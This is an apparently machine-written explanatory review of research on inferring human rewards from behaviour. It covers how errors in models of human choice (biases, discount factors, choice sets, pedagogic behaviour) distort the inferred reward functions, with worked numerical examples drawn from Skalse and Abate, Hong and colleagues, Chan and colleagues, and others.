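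Researchers can partly check a model of human choice by giving people a goal and observing what they do, but this only tests how people pursue goals set for them. For other wants, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behaviour alone cannot fully verify the model, however much of it is observed. Interviews and brain scans could add evidence, but the observer would then need a model of how people's wants affect their answers and brain activity.

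### Is loss aversion a mistake or a preference?

There are two ways to explain why the person in the earlier example turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $150. If loss aversion is a bias, the person really cares about the money, and an assistant should accept the bet for them, which would gain them $25 on average. If it is a preference, the person minds losing more than they enjoy winning, and the assistant should refuse. Both accounts predict the same choices, so behaviour alone can't show which is right.

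Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list loss aversion among the ways people systematically depart from optimal choice, where optimal means maximising expected utility. They also argue that a rational person need not maximise expected utility. So calling loss aversion an error requires a standard of rationality, and that standard is disputed.

Facts can still help distinguish a mistake from a preference. Someone who took 100 such bets would gain $2,500 on average and have less than a 2 percent chance of ending up behind. Suppose one person sees this calculation and says they would gladly take all 100 bets together, but keeps refusing each bet when it is offered. Their refusals look like a mistake by their own standards. Another person understands the calculation but replies that about fifty of the bets would lose and that each loss would spoil their evening, which sounds like a preference. It would also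 help to know whether losses spoil people's evenings as much as they expect.

But these facts don't determine how much a spoiled evening should count against the money, or whether a calm judgement about 100 bets should override a nervous one about the next bet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour giving more weight to decisions people make after longer deliberation, which is a sensible rule but also a normative one. To this extent the limit is one of principle, because a model can be right about people's choices and still depend on someone's view of which choices were mistakes.

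### Wants that form during the choice

Much research on decisions casts doubt on whether a person has a true reward function at all, which the argument so far has assumed. Slovic's *The construction of preference* describes the view that people often construct their preferences when asked about them. The main evidence is that different ways of asking about a preference give different answers when they should give the same one. In a typical *preference reversal*, a person chooses a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a bet with a small chance of a large prize, but puts a higher price on the second bet.

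No fixed pair of rewards fits both answers under the Boltzmann formula, because the choice requires the first bet to have the higher reward and the price requires the second to. An observer could treat one answer as biased, but would need a reason to trust the other. Slovic also reports that preferences shift with the wording of the problem. In *The Construction of Preference*, a later collection, Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people sometimes have to work out what they want on the spot, from whatever cues are at hand, including misleading ones.

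This evidence is compatible with people having some lasting wants. Hardly anyone's wish to avoid being burned, for example, depends on how the question is worded. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people build their preferences out of more stable values, in three stages. A person first *evaluates* the options by several separate standards, then *commensurates* the standards by weighing them against each other, and then *decides*. Suppose someone choosing between two flats rates the first at 8 for quiet and 3 for location, and the second at 4 and 8. With equal weights, the second flat wins by 6 to 5.5. After a noisy night, the person gives quiet a weight of 0.6 and location 0.4, so they now prefer the first flat by 6 to 5.6, even though their ratings are the same.

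If this is right, an observer could try to infer both the ratings and how the weights depend on circumstances. That is a larger task than inferring one reward function, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that decisions alone contain enough information for it. They suggest also drawing on what language models have learned about what words such as "helpful" mean.

Sometimes people cannot weigh two options against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a secure country without political freedom. A person may prefer neither and yet not find them equally good. A reward function cannot represent this, because it gives each option a number and so must rank one higher or rank them equally. Suppose the person is evenly torn, and the observer gives both countries the same reward. If one country then improves enough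 to raise its reward by 0.5, a Boltzmann model with β = 5 predicts that the person will choose it 92 percent of the time, but the person may still be torn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have such incomplete preferences, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximations.

If a person's preference isn't settled before they choose, there is no true reward function for the model to recover. This makes it impossible in principle to infer a single fixed reward in such cases, though richer descriptions of what people want might avoid the problem. For example, a range of values instead of a single number can represent a person who is torn.

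### Narrow domains and flexible learners

An entirely accurate model is most plausible in a narrow domain, an exception that Skalse and Abate allow for. In a lift, people nearly always press the button for the floor they want. A model that assumes this, with a small chance of a slip, leaves almost nothing out, because there are few situations and few relevant biases, and most people have settled on a floor before they get in. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values on one scale. But in the lift, someone's choice of button shows only which floor they want, not whether they want to be at work.

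A model of human choice could be entirely accurate only in a very narrow domain. Kim and colleagues used road-crossing and overtaking tasks with only five actions and a simple score. Even so, their best model that included a reward predicted people's moves less well than plain imitation did, so it had missed some regularities in the behaviour.

A more general reply is that a large neural network, with enough data, could in principle match people's choice probabilities arbitrarily closely in the kinds of situation it was trained on. It would not need names for the biases or a theory of how they interact, and it could use people's past choices to learn how they differ from one another. This is a good reply to the practical limits on accuracy, and the success of models trained on large collections of human choices supports it.

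More data helps much less with limits that exist in principle. Loss aversion could be a mistake or a real preference, and the same choice probabilities fit both accounts, so even learning those probabilities perfectly wouldn't show which account is right. If the people who label a network's training rewards treat loss aversion as a mistake, more data will only make the network correct for it more precisely, even if it is a real preference.

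## How far can a small error in the model distort the inferred reward?

No behavioural model of real people will be entirely accurate, so the usefulness of reward inference depends on how a small error in the model affects the inferred reward. If small errors in the model cause only small errors in the reward, every improvement in the model is worth having, but if they can reverse the reward, a nearly accurate model may be little safer than a crude one. Researchers have proved results that support both possibilities.

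### When one reward function is as good as another

An inferred reward function can differ from the true one and still be accurate enough, since doubling every reward, for instance, leaves the best course of action unchanged. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, by a stricter standard, if they rank all policies in the same order. The full ranking matters when a machine can't find the best policy and has to choose between flawed ones.

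Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

- *Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- *Potential shaping* moves reward between earlier and later steps. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for going from s to s'. After discounting, whatever one step adds the next step takes away, so all paths from the same starting state gain or lose the same total.
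- *Redistribution* moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. If a bus is late half the time, a reward of 2 for a punctual bus and 0 for a late one is equivalent to a reward of 1 either way.

As before, let f be the assumed behavioural model and g the true mapping from wants to behaviour. Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

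1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the reward functions R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
2. f can produce every policy that g can produce.
3. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
4. f and g are different.

Condition 1 is central to the definition. If a person with reward R₂ behaves according to g, and the observer finds a reward R₁ that explains this behaviour under f, then R₁ must be as good as the true reward R₂. Condition 2 ensures that the observer never sees behaviour that is impossible under the model. Condition 3 requires the model to work when it is correct, which excludes models that succeed only because g happens not to produce the behaviour on which they fail. Condition 4 just requires some misspecification.

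### What each standard model tolerates

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the optimal actions most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | Only a wrong α |

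The optimality model fails because each pattern of optimal actions belongs to exactly one class of equivalent reward functions. A person who departs from the pattern for their own reward therefore produces the pattern for another class, and the observer infers a reward from that class instead.

Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality is much less harmful if only the best action matters. Suppose a person values tea most, then coffee, then juice, but chooses tea 60 percent of the time, coffee 5 percent and juice 35 percent. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will correctly infer that tea is best but will wrongly rank juice above coffee.

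Many biases fall outside even this broad class because they make a suboptimal action the most common one. One example is a smoker who usually lights up even though quitting would be better by their own values. Another is someone who maximises causal entropy. Suppose this person, with α = 1, chooses between a single road worth 5.2 and a junction with two onward roads worth 5 each. They value the junction at 5.69 because it offers a choice, so they head for it about 62 percent of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality would wrongly conclude that the junction leads to more reward.

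### Measuring how wrong a reward function is

Two reward functions are either equivalent or not, so testing for equivalence can't distinguish a small error from a severe one. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replaced equivalence with a measure of the distance between reward functions.

Simply comparing the numbers would mislead. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the numbers greatly but changes no decision. Conversely, rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together, but swapping them reverses every preference between the two options. STARC metrics (short for "standardised reward comparison") remove the irrelevant differences first. The version that Skalse and Abate use has three steps:

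1. Among all the reward functions that shaping and redistribution can produce from the original, take the smallest, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared rewards.
2. Divide it by its size, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Do the same for the other reward function, and take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

Suppose a person only chooses between three drinks, with tea worth 2, coffee 1 and juice 0. Shaping can only add the same amount to every drink's value, so the smallest reward it can produce is 1, 0 and −1. Dividing this by its size, √2, gives 0.71, 0 and −0.71. If an observer gets tea right but swaps the values of coffee and juice, the same steps give 0.71, −0.71 and 0. The distance between the two results is 1, and the STARC distance is half of that, 0.5.

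A STARC distance of 0 means two reward functions rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in exactly the opposite order. Skalse and Abate treat 0.5 as a very large error and describe it as roughly the distance between reward functions at right angles, although by their formula that distance is 0.71.

The STARC distance is useful because it bounds the harm an error can do. Suppose a machine switches to a policy that scores at least as high as the old one under the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate proved that the true loss is at most a constant times the STARC distance times the gap between the best and worst policies. They also proved that for some such switch the loss is at least another constant times the same product. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. In the drinks example, replacing coffee with juice raises the inferred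 reward by 1 but lowers the true reward by 1, which is half of the full range.

Given a distance between reward functions, we can modify the definition of robustness slightly and call a model ε-robust if the reward functions in conditions 1 and 3 are at most ε apart. Skalse and Abate found that the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models are ε-robust to an error exactly when the person acts as the model predicts for some reward function within ε of their real one. They admit that it is hard to tell whether a particular bias meets this condition. When ε is small, the optimality model is not ε-robust to any error except in trivial environments, because reward functions with the same optimal policies can rank the other policies very differently.

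### Slightly wrong probabilities

A model's predicted probabilities might always be close to the real ones. Skalse and Abate proved that such a model keeps the error in the inferred reward small exactly when very different reward functions always lead to clearly different policies. Otherwise, a slight shift in behaviour could make one reward function look like a very different one.

No continuous model meets this condition for any shift, however small, unless we accept an error as large as a complete reversal. A model is continuous if small changes in reward cause small changes in the policy, as they do in both Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. Suppose a person with β = 1 values tea 0.01 more than coffee. They choose tea 50.25 percent of the time, and would choose it 49.75 percent of the time if the preference were reversed. An error of half a percentage point in the model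 is therefore enough to reverse the inferred ranking, which is a STARC distance of 1.

That is less serious than it sounds, because choosing the wrong drink reduces this person's reward by only 0.01. But choices may also be nearly even because someone chooses unreliably. With β = 0.001 and a difference of 10, the probabilities are the same as before, but the mistake reduces the reward by 10. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that reward functions so close to zero may be rare, but requiring rewards to have some minimum size does not solve the problem, because only the difference between rewards affects the choice. Rewards of 100.01 and 100 are both large but differ by only 0.01.

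### A discount factor that is off by 0.01

Errors in the discount factor can be more serious. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that any error in it, however small, removes the guarantee of inferring the right optimal policies. A year later, they showed that a nearly correct discount factor may not lead to a nearly correct reward function, contrary to what they had presumed when they left the question open in 2023. However close the assumed discount factor is to the real one, the STARC distance between the inferred and real reward functions is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. This applies to every model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping, including all three standard ones, in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

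Their explanation uses an environment with three states, where a person can go straight to the end or make a detour. Suppose the detour is a training course with a reward of −905 now and 1,000 one step later, while going straight home gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the course is worth −905 + 900 = −5 to the person. If β = 1, the person enrols less than 1 percent of the time.

An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.91 sees these choices and infers rewards that make the course worth −5. But at 0.91, the person's true rewards make the course worth −905 + 910 = 5. An assistant that plans with the same discount factor should therefore recommend the course, but if it uses the inferred rewards, it will advise against taking it. Since this is the only decision, the ranking is exactly reversed and the STARC distance is 1.

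Evaluating the rewards at the person's own discount factor does not restore the guarantee. The observer's model fits equally well with any reward x now and y later for which x + 0.91y = −5, such as 905 now and −1,000 later. At the person's discount factor of 0.9, those rewards make the course worth 5, when its true value is −5. Reducing the error in the discount factor from 0.01 to 0.0001 still allows the same reversal, with rewards a hundred times larger.

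The example depends on two large rewards that almost cancel. If they were −5 and 10, the course would be worth 4 at one discount factor and 4.1 at the other, and the error would hardly matter. Outside knowledge also helps. An observer who knew that the course costs 905 would infer a later benefit of 989 instead of 1,000, an error of about 1 percent. Skalse and Abate note that in the extreme case where a single transition carries all the reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal, so a wrong one may do no harm. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all possible reward functions, but the typical error may still be small.

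### Wrong beliefs about what actions do

The same negative result holds for errors in the transition probabilities. An observer makes such an error by assuming that a person knows what the buttons do when the person doesn't. An error about one action in one state is enough to distort the inferred reward.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a slippery grid whose edges wrap around. A person who tries to move right goes straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each a third of the time. One reward function gives 1 for every rightward move, straight or diagonal. Another gives −1 for a straight move right and 2 for each diagonal one. Both give the opposite amounts for moves to the left, and nothing for moves straight up or down. Trying to move right on this grid earns 1 on average under either reward function, so a person behaves the same way under both.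 On firm ground, where every move goes where the person aims it, the person would go right under the first and left under the second.

This also explains why the threshold is 0.5. On firm ground, the two reward functions are at the maximum distance of 1. An observer who sees the same behaviour in both cases must infer the same reward function each time, and that function is at least 0.5 away from at least one of the two.

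### Small differences between people and the model

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They measure the error in a behavioural model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from real behaviour:

KL = Σ_a p(a) × ln[ p(a) / q(a) ]

Here p(a) is the real probability of action a and q(a) is the model's. The divergence is zero if the two always agree, and it grows quickly when the model gives a low probability to something the person often does. If a person chooses tea 80 percent of the time and coffee otherwise, a model that predicts 70 percent for tea has a divergence of 0.026. At 99 percent the divergence is 0.43, and at 100 percent it is infinite.

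The reward function depends on one or more unknown numbers, θ, such as the value of reaching a goal. The observer chooses the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable under the model. Hong and colleagues measure the error in the inferred reward as the squared distance between this estimate and the true θ.

Their first result is as pessimistic as any in Skalse and Abate's papers. It applies to any environment with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal, and to any assumed model and set of recorded actions. In each case, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model, in every state and for every reward function, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half its maximum possible value. The recorded actions are also the ones that person is most likely to take.

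To construct this person, Hong and colleagues choose a true θ far from the one that the observer will infer. The person follows the model exactly, except that under the true θ they are much more likely than the model predicts to act within a tiny interval around each recorded action. The true θ therefore makes the recorded actions most probable, but the observer infers a different θ because they don't know about these intervals. Since the intervals are tiny, they hardly change the person's overall behaviour, and the KL divergence stays small.

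In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. Low numbers earn more if θ is near 0, and high numbers earn more if it is near 1. The person's θ is near 0, but a quirk makes them a billion times more likely to choose a number in a tiny interval around 1. An observer who sees them choose 1 infers that θ is near 1, the largest possible error. But if the interval is only a trillionth wide, the person chooses a number in it less than once in a thousand choices. The number 1 is the most probable choice only in the sense that no other interval of the same width is more likely.

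Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk must match the recorded data exactly. The construction also needs continuous actions, since a choice between a few buttons can't be divided into tiny ranges.

### A bound on the average error

Their positive result avoids these cases by adding a condition:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

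The error is an average over the datasets the person might produce, and the divergence is an average over the states they visit, given their true reward. The condition is that both the real policy and the model are *strongly log-concave* in θ. This means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least an amount c.

The bound follows from the shape of that curve. With plenty of data, the average log-probability of the person's actions has a single peak as θ varies, and the observer's estimate is at that peak. No setting of the model can predict the person better than their real policy does, so the average at the true θ is below the peak by at most the KL divergence, D. If the curve bends downward by at least c, the true θ is at most √(2D/c) from the estimate.

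For example, suppose θ, which lies between −3 and 3, is how much more a person values tea than coffee. The model is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, which leaves out a habit that adds 0.54 to the person's log-odds of choosing tea. If θ is 0.85, the model predicts that the person chooses tea 70 percent of the time, but they choose it 80 percent of the time. The observer infers that θ is 1.39, so the squared error is 0.29. The constant c is about 0.027, which gives a bound of about 1.9. This bound is loose but still useful, since the squared error could have been as large as 36 for some values of θ.

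The bound weakens quickly as the range of possible rewards grows. When one drink is much better, the person almost always chooses it, and changing θ further barely affects the probabilities. If θ could be anywhere from −10 to 10, c would fall to about 0.00003 and the bound would rise to about 1,900, although the squared error could not exceed 400.

The condition fails completely if an action becomes less likely as θ rises and then more likely again. Hong and colleagues give an example on a grid of nine squares, where moving up is optimal if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. The log-probability of moving up then dips in the middle, so the log-likelihood may have two peaks, and a small error in the model could move the estimate from one to the other. This environment is not designed to deceive the observer. Hong and colleagues argue from their experiments that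 many natural biases satisfy the condition, but they have not established how often real people do.

They also derived bounds on the KL divergence for particular biases. For a short-sighted person with a discount factor of γ\*, when the model assumes γ̃, the bound is:

average KL divergence ≤ 2 × |A| × R_max × |γ̃ − γ\*| / [ (1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*) ]

|A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. With 5 actions, a maximum reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, the bound is 10 × 0.09 / (0.01 × 0.1) = 900. For comparison, a model that guesses, giving each of the five actions a probability of 20 percent, never has a divergence above ln 5, or about 1.6. A limit of 900 therefore reveals nothing about this model, and it must still be multiplied by 2/c to limit the error in the reward. If the person's discount factor is 0.9, an assumed value above it must be within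 about 0.0016 before the bound is tighter than the one for guessing. The corresponding bound for false beliefs about transitions has (1 − γ)² in the denominator and is loose for the same reason.

### Tests on grids and in Lunar Lander

Because the bounds are loose, the evidence that errors stay small in practice comes mainly from experiments. Hong and colleagues used three grids of 8 by 4 squares. Reaching the goal was worth 3, which the observer had to infer. A nearer stopping point was worth 1, lava trapped the person with no reward, and 30 percent of moves went in an unintended direction. The observer assumed noisily optimal behaviour. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, which made them too willing to pass the lava on the way to the goal. Others were short-sighted and settled for the nearer reward.

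In both cases, the error in the inferred reward rose with the KL divergence, and small divergences led to small errors. The divergence predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did. In one grid, the same mistake about slipping distorted the reward more than in the other grids, but it also changed behaviour more.

A version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls gave similar results. The unknown quantity was the horizontal position of the landing pad. Some simulated players misjudged the power of the thrusters, and others had not finished learning the game.

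In a test with human data, ten people played a version with simple buttons and often crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. Hong and colleagues pooled the recordings, trained one network to imitate them, and treated this network as the real human policy. The observer's model mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. As the human policy's share of the mixture grew, both the divergence and the error in the inferred position fell.

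This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The network represented an average of ten players, so the test could not show what happens when a model fits the average person but not the individual. The model also improved by moving straight towards the policy it was meant to match, whereas a psychologist who corrects one bias may leave another that the first had been cancelling out. Finally, in this and all the other experiments, the observer had to infer only one number within a fixed range.

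### Why the two conclusions differ

The theorems are compatible. Skalse and Abate ask whether a model is safe for every reward function a person might have, so one bad case is enough for a negative answer. Hong and colleagues' bound concerns the average error for one true reward function, and their worst-case theorem is as negative as Skalse and Abate's result. Skalse and Abate point out that their framework can also handle likely cases. If the true reward almost certainly belongs to a restricted set, and the observer considers only that set, the model only needs to be robust within that set. They have not worked out which realistic sets would be small enough to help.

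The measures of error differ too. If tea is worth 0.01 more than coffee and the observer infers the reverse, the squared error is tiny but the STARC distance is 1. If the observer infers that tea is worth 100 more, the squared error is huge but the STARC distance is 0. Skalse and Abate object to squared distance for this reason. Hong and colleagues chose squared distance because they wanted a measure that did not depend on where someone would later use the reward, and they suggest better measures as future work. Squared distance can miss a reversed preference, but STARC distance gives a reversal between two nearly equal drinks the same error as one between safety and injury.

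The most important difference is that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best under the correct model. They set partial identifiability aside as a separate problem, but Skalse and Abate's results on discount factors and transitions depend on it. In the training course example, the observer could trade reward now against reward later without changing the fit, which allowed a discount error of 0.01 to reverse the ranking. Once the observer knew the cost of the course, the same error shifted the estimate by about 1 percent.

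Strong log-concavity also excludes the freedom to change the reward by potential shaping. Shaping does not change the behaviour that the standard models predict, so the likelihood is completely flat in that direction, no positive c exists, and the bound does not apply. The bound can apply only after something other than the behaviour, such as a known cost or a simple form for the reward function, has fixed the amounts that shaping could change.

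Hong and colleagues' optimism is therefore best supported when the observer already knows most of the reward function and needs to infer only a few numbers. Skalse and Abate's warning matters more when the reward function could take almost any form, as when a large neural network represents it. Hong and colleagues also warn that someone who relies on their bound where its conditions fail could infer a catastrophically bad reward without knowing it.

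## When is an approximate model good enough, and which errors do least harm?

Chan and colleagues measured how much an observer loses by using a rough model of the ordinary biases in their catalogue, since theorems about worst cases and averages do not show this. They generated 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states carried an unknown reward that could take four values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The researchers simulated people with each bias at several strengths, recorded 3, 15 or 30 actions at a time, and used Bayes' rule to calculate the exact probability of every reward function. A poor result therefore could not come from an imperfect neural network, as it may have in Shah and colleagues' experiments.

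The score was log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the true reward function, so lower is better. An observer who ignores the behaviour gives each reward function a probability of 1/64, for a log loss of ln 64, or 4.16.

### Worse than learning nothing

One observer treated everybody as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. With some biased people, this observer ended with a higher log loss than it started with, so it would have done better to ignore their behaviour. Using the wrong model also harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did. When an observer modelled each bias correctly, its scores were fairly similar across biases.

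Chan and colleagues give an example on a small grid with a large reward at the top and a smaller one at the bottom. A person who looks at most four steps ahead notices only the bottom reward and walks to it. The Boltzmann observer assumes that the person considered both rewards, and concludes that the bottom one can't be much smaller than the top one.

A wrong model can be worse than no model because it makes the observer confident in a wrong answer. In the earlier example of choosing between a near and a far item, the observer who assumed a discount factor of 0.9 put the odds against the truth at 85 million to one after five near choices. This gives a log loss of about 18, compared with 0.69 for an observer who ignored the choices.

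There are two reasons not to read too much into this result. First, log loss penalises confident errors heavily even when they would not change any decision. Second, Chan and colleagues fixed the Boltzmann observer's β at 10, and Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. A lower β, or one fitted to each person, might have done less harm.

### The right bias at the wrong strength

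An observer rarely knows exactly how short-sighted or optimistic someone is, but observers who assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength still inferred rewards better than the Boltzmann observer in many cases. The kind of bias did not have to be exactly right either. When simulated people looked only a fixed number of steps ahead, an observer who assumed they had a low discount factor still did better than the Boltzmann observer. An observer who assumed a fixed horizon for people with a low discount factor also did better.

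The example of the near and far items shows when a rough model can help and when it stops helping. The person's discount factor is 0.5 and the far item is worth 10, but the observer thinks it may be worth only 4. After the person chooses the near item five times, an observer who knows the discount factor assigns a probability of 60 percent to the wrong value, 4. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.6 assigns it 77 percent, which is worse but still leaves plenty of doubt.

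With much more data, though, the observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.6 would become certain of the wrong value. The person takes the near item 85 percent of the time. The observer's model predicts 89 percent if the far item is worth 4 and 70 percent if it is worth 10, so the wrong value, 4, fits better. An observer who assumes 0.55 would eventually settle on the right value, 10, because the predictions are then 91 and 79 percent. A rough model may therefore be good enough for a few observations but not for thousands. Chan and colleagues' longest records contained 30 actions, so their results do not show how rough models perform with far more data.

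### What a bias can reveal

Chan and colleagues found that every kind of bias except loss aversion made inference more accurate at some strength, provided that the observer modelled it correctly. They had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from. With 30 actions, strong optimists (ω = 3.16) were the most informative, followed by people who treated likely and unlikely outcomes as almost equally probable, and then by Boltzmann-rational people with β = 10.

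A rational person may behave identically under many different reward functions. Someone who always picks the better drink chooses tea every time, whether it is worth one unit more than coffee or two. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 chooses tea 73 percent of the time if the difference is one unit and 88 percent if it is two, so an observer who sees enough choices can tell which it is. Similarly, on a slippery grid, a rational person steps away from a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, while an optimist shows which is larger by risking the hole to head for it.

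Mutual information measures how much behaviour can reveal:

I(R; π) = H(R) − H(R | π)

H(R) is the observer's uncertainty about the reward function before seeing any behaviour, and H(R | π) is the average uncertainty that remains after learning the person's policy π. If every reward function leads to the same policy, the mutual information, H(R) − H(R | π), is zero, and no inference method can reduce the observer's uncertainty. Chan and colleagues proved that in some environments rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while Boltzmann-rational behaviour reveals it completely.

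They found the same effect in a driving simulator with four possible reward functions, where an observer who learned nothing would have a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. A second method picks the single best-fitting reward function, and the last column of the table gives the normalised true reward that a car earns by planning with that function.

| Steps the driver planned ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward function | Normalised return |
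|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% | 0.856 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two other cars, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about their reward functions. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. At three steps, log loss fell by 0.696, about the reduction expected if two of the four reward functions led to overtaking and two to merging (ln 2, or 0.693). At five steps it fell by 0.562, the reduction expected if three reward functions led to one manoeuvre and one to the other.

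Log loss should not be the only measure, as the last column shows. The observer learned less from five-step drivers than from three-step drivers, but the reward it inferred from them led to slightly better driving. Even with the reward inferred from seven-step drivers, the car earned a return of 0.856.

These benefits are harder to obtain than the protection a rough model gives. Chan and colleagues say that learning more from a biased person than from a rational one still requires a precise model of the bias. Extreme biases often made inference worse. Chan and colleagues also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues managed to train people to follow a model when comparing clips, but in one case the rewards inferred from their answers got worse.

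Chan and colleagues' experiments used only simulated people, and real people are less predictable. In a user study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated examples of simulated behaviour. They often gave different ratings to examples that earned similar rewards, which simulated raters did not do. These differences may reflect preferences that the official reward left out, or just inconsistency.

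### Options the person did not have

A behavioural model also includes an assumption about which options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, and who never noticed a cheaper pack with more peanuts. An observer who thinks the shopper compared the two packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

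The harm from such a mistake depends on which options the observer gets wrong. Suppose a shopper sees only two otherwise identical packs, priced at $4 and $5, and buys the cheaper one. The observer initially thinks each extra dollar is equally likely to lower or raise the shopper's reward by one unit, and uses the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

| Packs the observer thinks the shopper considered | Probability that the shopper prefers low prices |
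|---|---|
| $4 and $5 (correct) | 73% |
| $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5 | 12% |
| $1, $2, $3 and $4 | 5% |

In the last row, the shopper seems to have picked the most expensive pack available, so the observer concludes the opposite of the truth. Adding the $5 pack weakens this conclusion without correcting it.

Freedman and colleagues ran a similar comparison on four grids containing lava. Simulated people chose the best path from a limited set, and a robot that assumed a different set inferred their rewards. The researchers measured regret, the true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the right set. The robot did worst when its set included a path better than any the person had but left out some of the person's paths. Mean regret was then 2.06, but the median was zero, so a few very bad cases account for the average. In one such case, the least bad path available to the person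 was the longest path with the most lava in the robot's set, so the robot inferred that the person liked both lava and long paths.

An error about the choice set is harmless on average when the person's best option is in both the true set and the set the robot assumes, and one set contains the other. Mean regret was 0.04 when the robot's set was too small and −0.04 when it was too large. The two cancel exactly because the person makes the same choice from either set. Suppose a robot that assumes set X when the truth is Y scores 3 points lower than a robot that knows the right set. A robot that assumes Y when the truth is X must then score 3 points higher than one that knows the right set. If both mistakes are equally likely, the expected regret is zero.

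Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. This is reasonable advice, but assuming too many can still do harm, as it did with the peanut shopper. When the robot's set contained all of the person's options as well as a better one, mean regret was 0.23, about a ninth of the regret in the worst class. In another test, simulated people considered only paths that ended at the goal, and so missed one that avoided the lava entirely. The robot assumed that they had considered it, and its regret was 0.67. Freedman and colleagues chose most of the sets at random, so the averages do not show how often real people's oversights are harmful.

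### Acting or teaching?

People may behave differently when they know that a machine is learning from them. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a *literal* person, who simply pursues a goal, with a *pedagogic* person, who acts to reveal the goal. Suppose a robot is learning whether it may walk on the grass, and starts with equal probabilities for yes and no. If walking on the grass is allowed, a literal person uses the grass and the pavement equally often, but a pedagogic person always uses the grass to show that it is allowed.

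The robot sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it puts the probability that the grass is forbidden at 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 67 percent. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden. But a literal person who is free to use the grass still takes the pavement half the time, and each time the robot that assumes a pedagogic person will be certain and wrong. A robot that mistakes a pedagogic person for a literal one is only less sure than it could be.

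Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry is general. In any task where the person and robot share a payoff, a robot that takes a teacher literally does at least as well as one that expects teaching from a literal person. The proof compares both pairs with a third, in which the person is literal and the robot correctly takes them literally. Replacing that person with a teacher cannot lower the payoff, because they define teaching as behaviour that serves such a robot at least as well. Replacing the robot instead with one that expects teaching cannot raise the payoff, because taking a literal person literally is already the best response.

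They then used data from 60 people who had walked through grids with coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or deducted points, giving eight possible reward functions. Some participants only had to score points, while others also knew that a learner would watch them and earn points from what it learned. As predicted, assuming that people were teaching when they were only trying to score points gave the worst results. But even when people were trying to teach, taking them literally worked at least as well as assuming they were teaching. That difference was not statistically significant, so it is safest to conclude that assuming teaching brought no benefit.

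One reason is that not everyone who tries to teach does so as the pedagogic model predicts. The literal model described 30 percent of the would-be teachers better than the pedagogic model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the gap, because the pedagogic robot was still more accurate than the literal robot in that simulation, so real participants must have departed from the model in other ways too.

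Milli and Dragan also tried a model in which each action had some chance of being literal and some chance of being pedagogic. It predicted the would-be teachers' behaviour far better than either model alone, but a robot using it inferred their rewards no more accurately.

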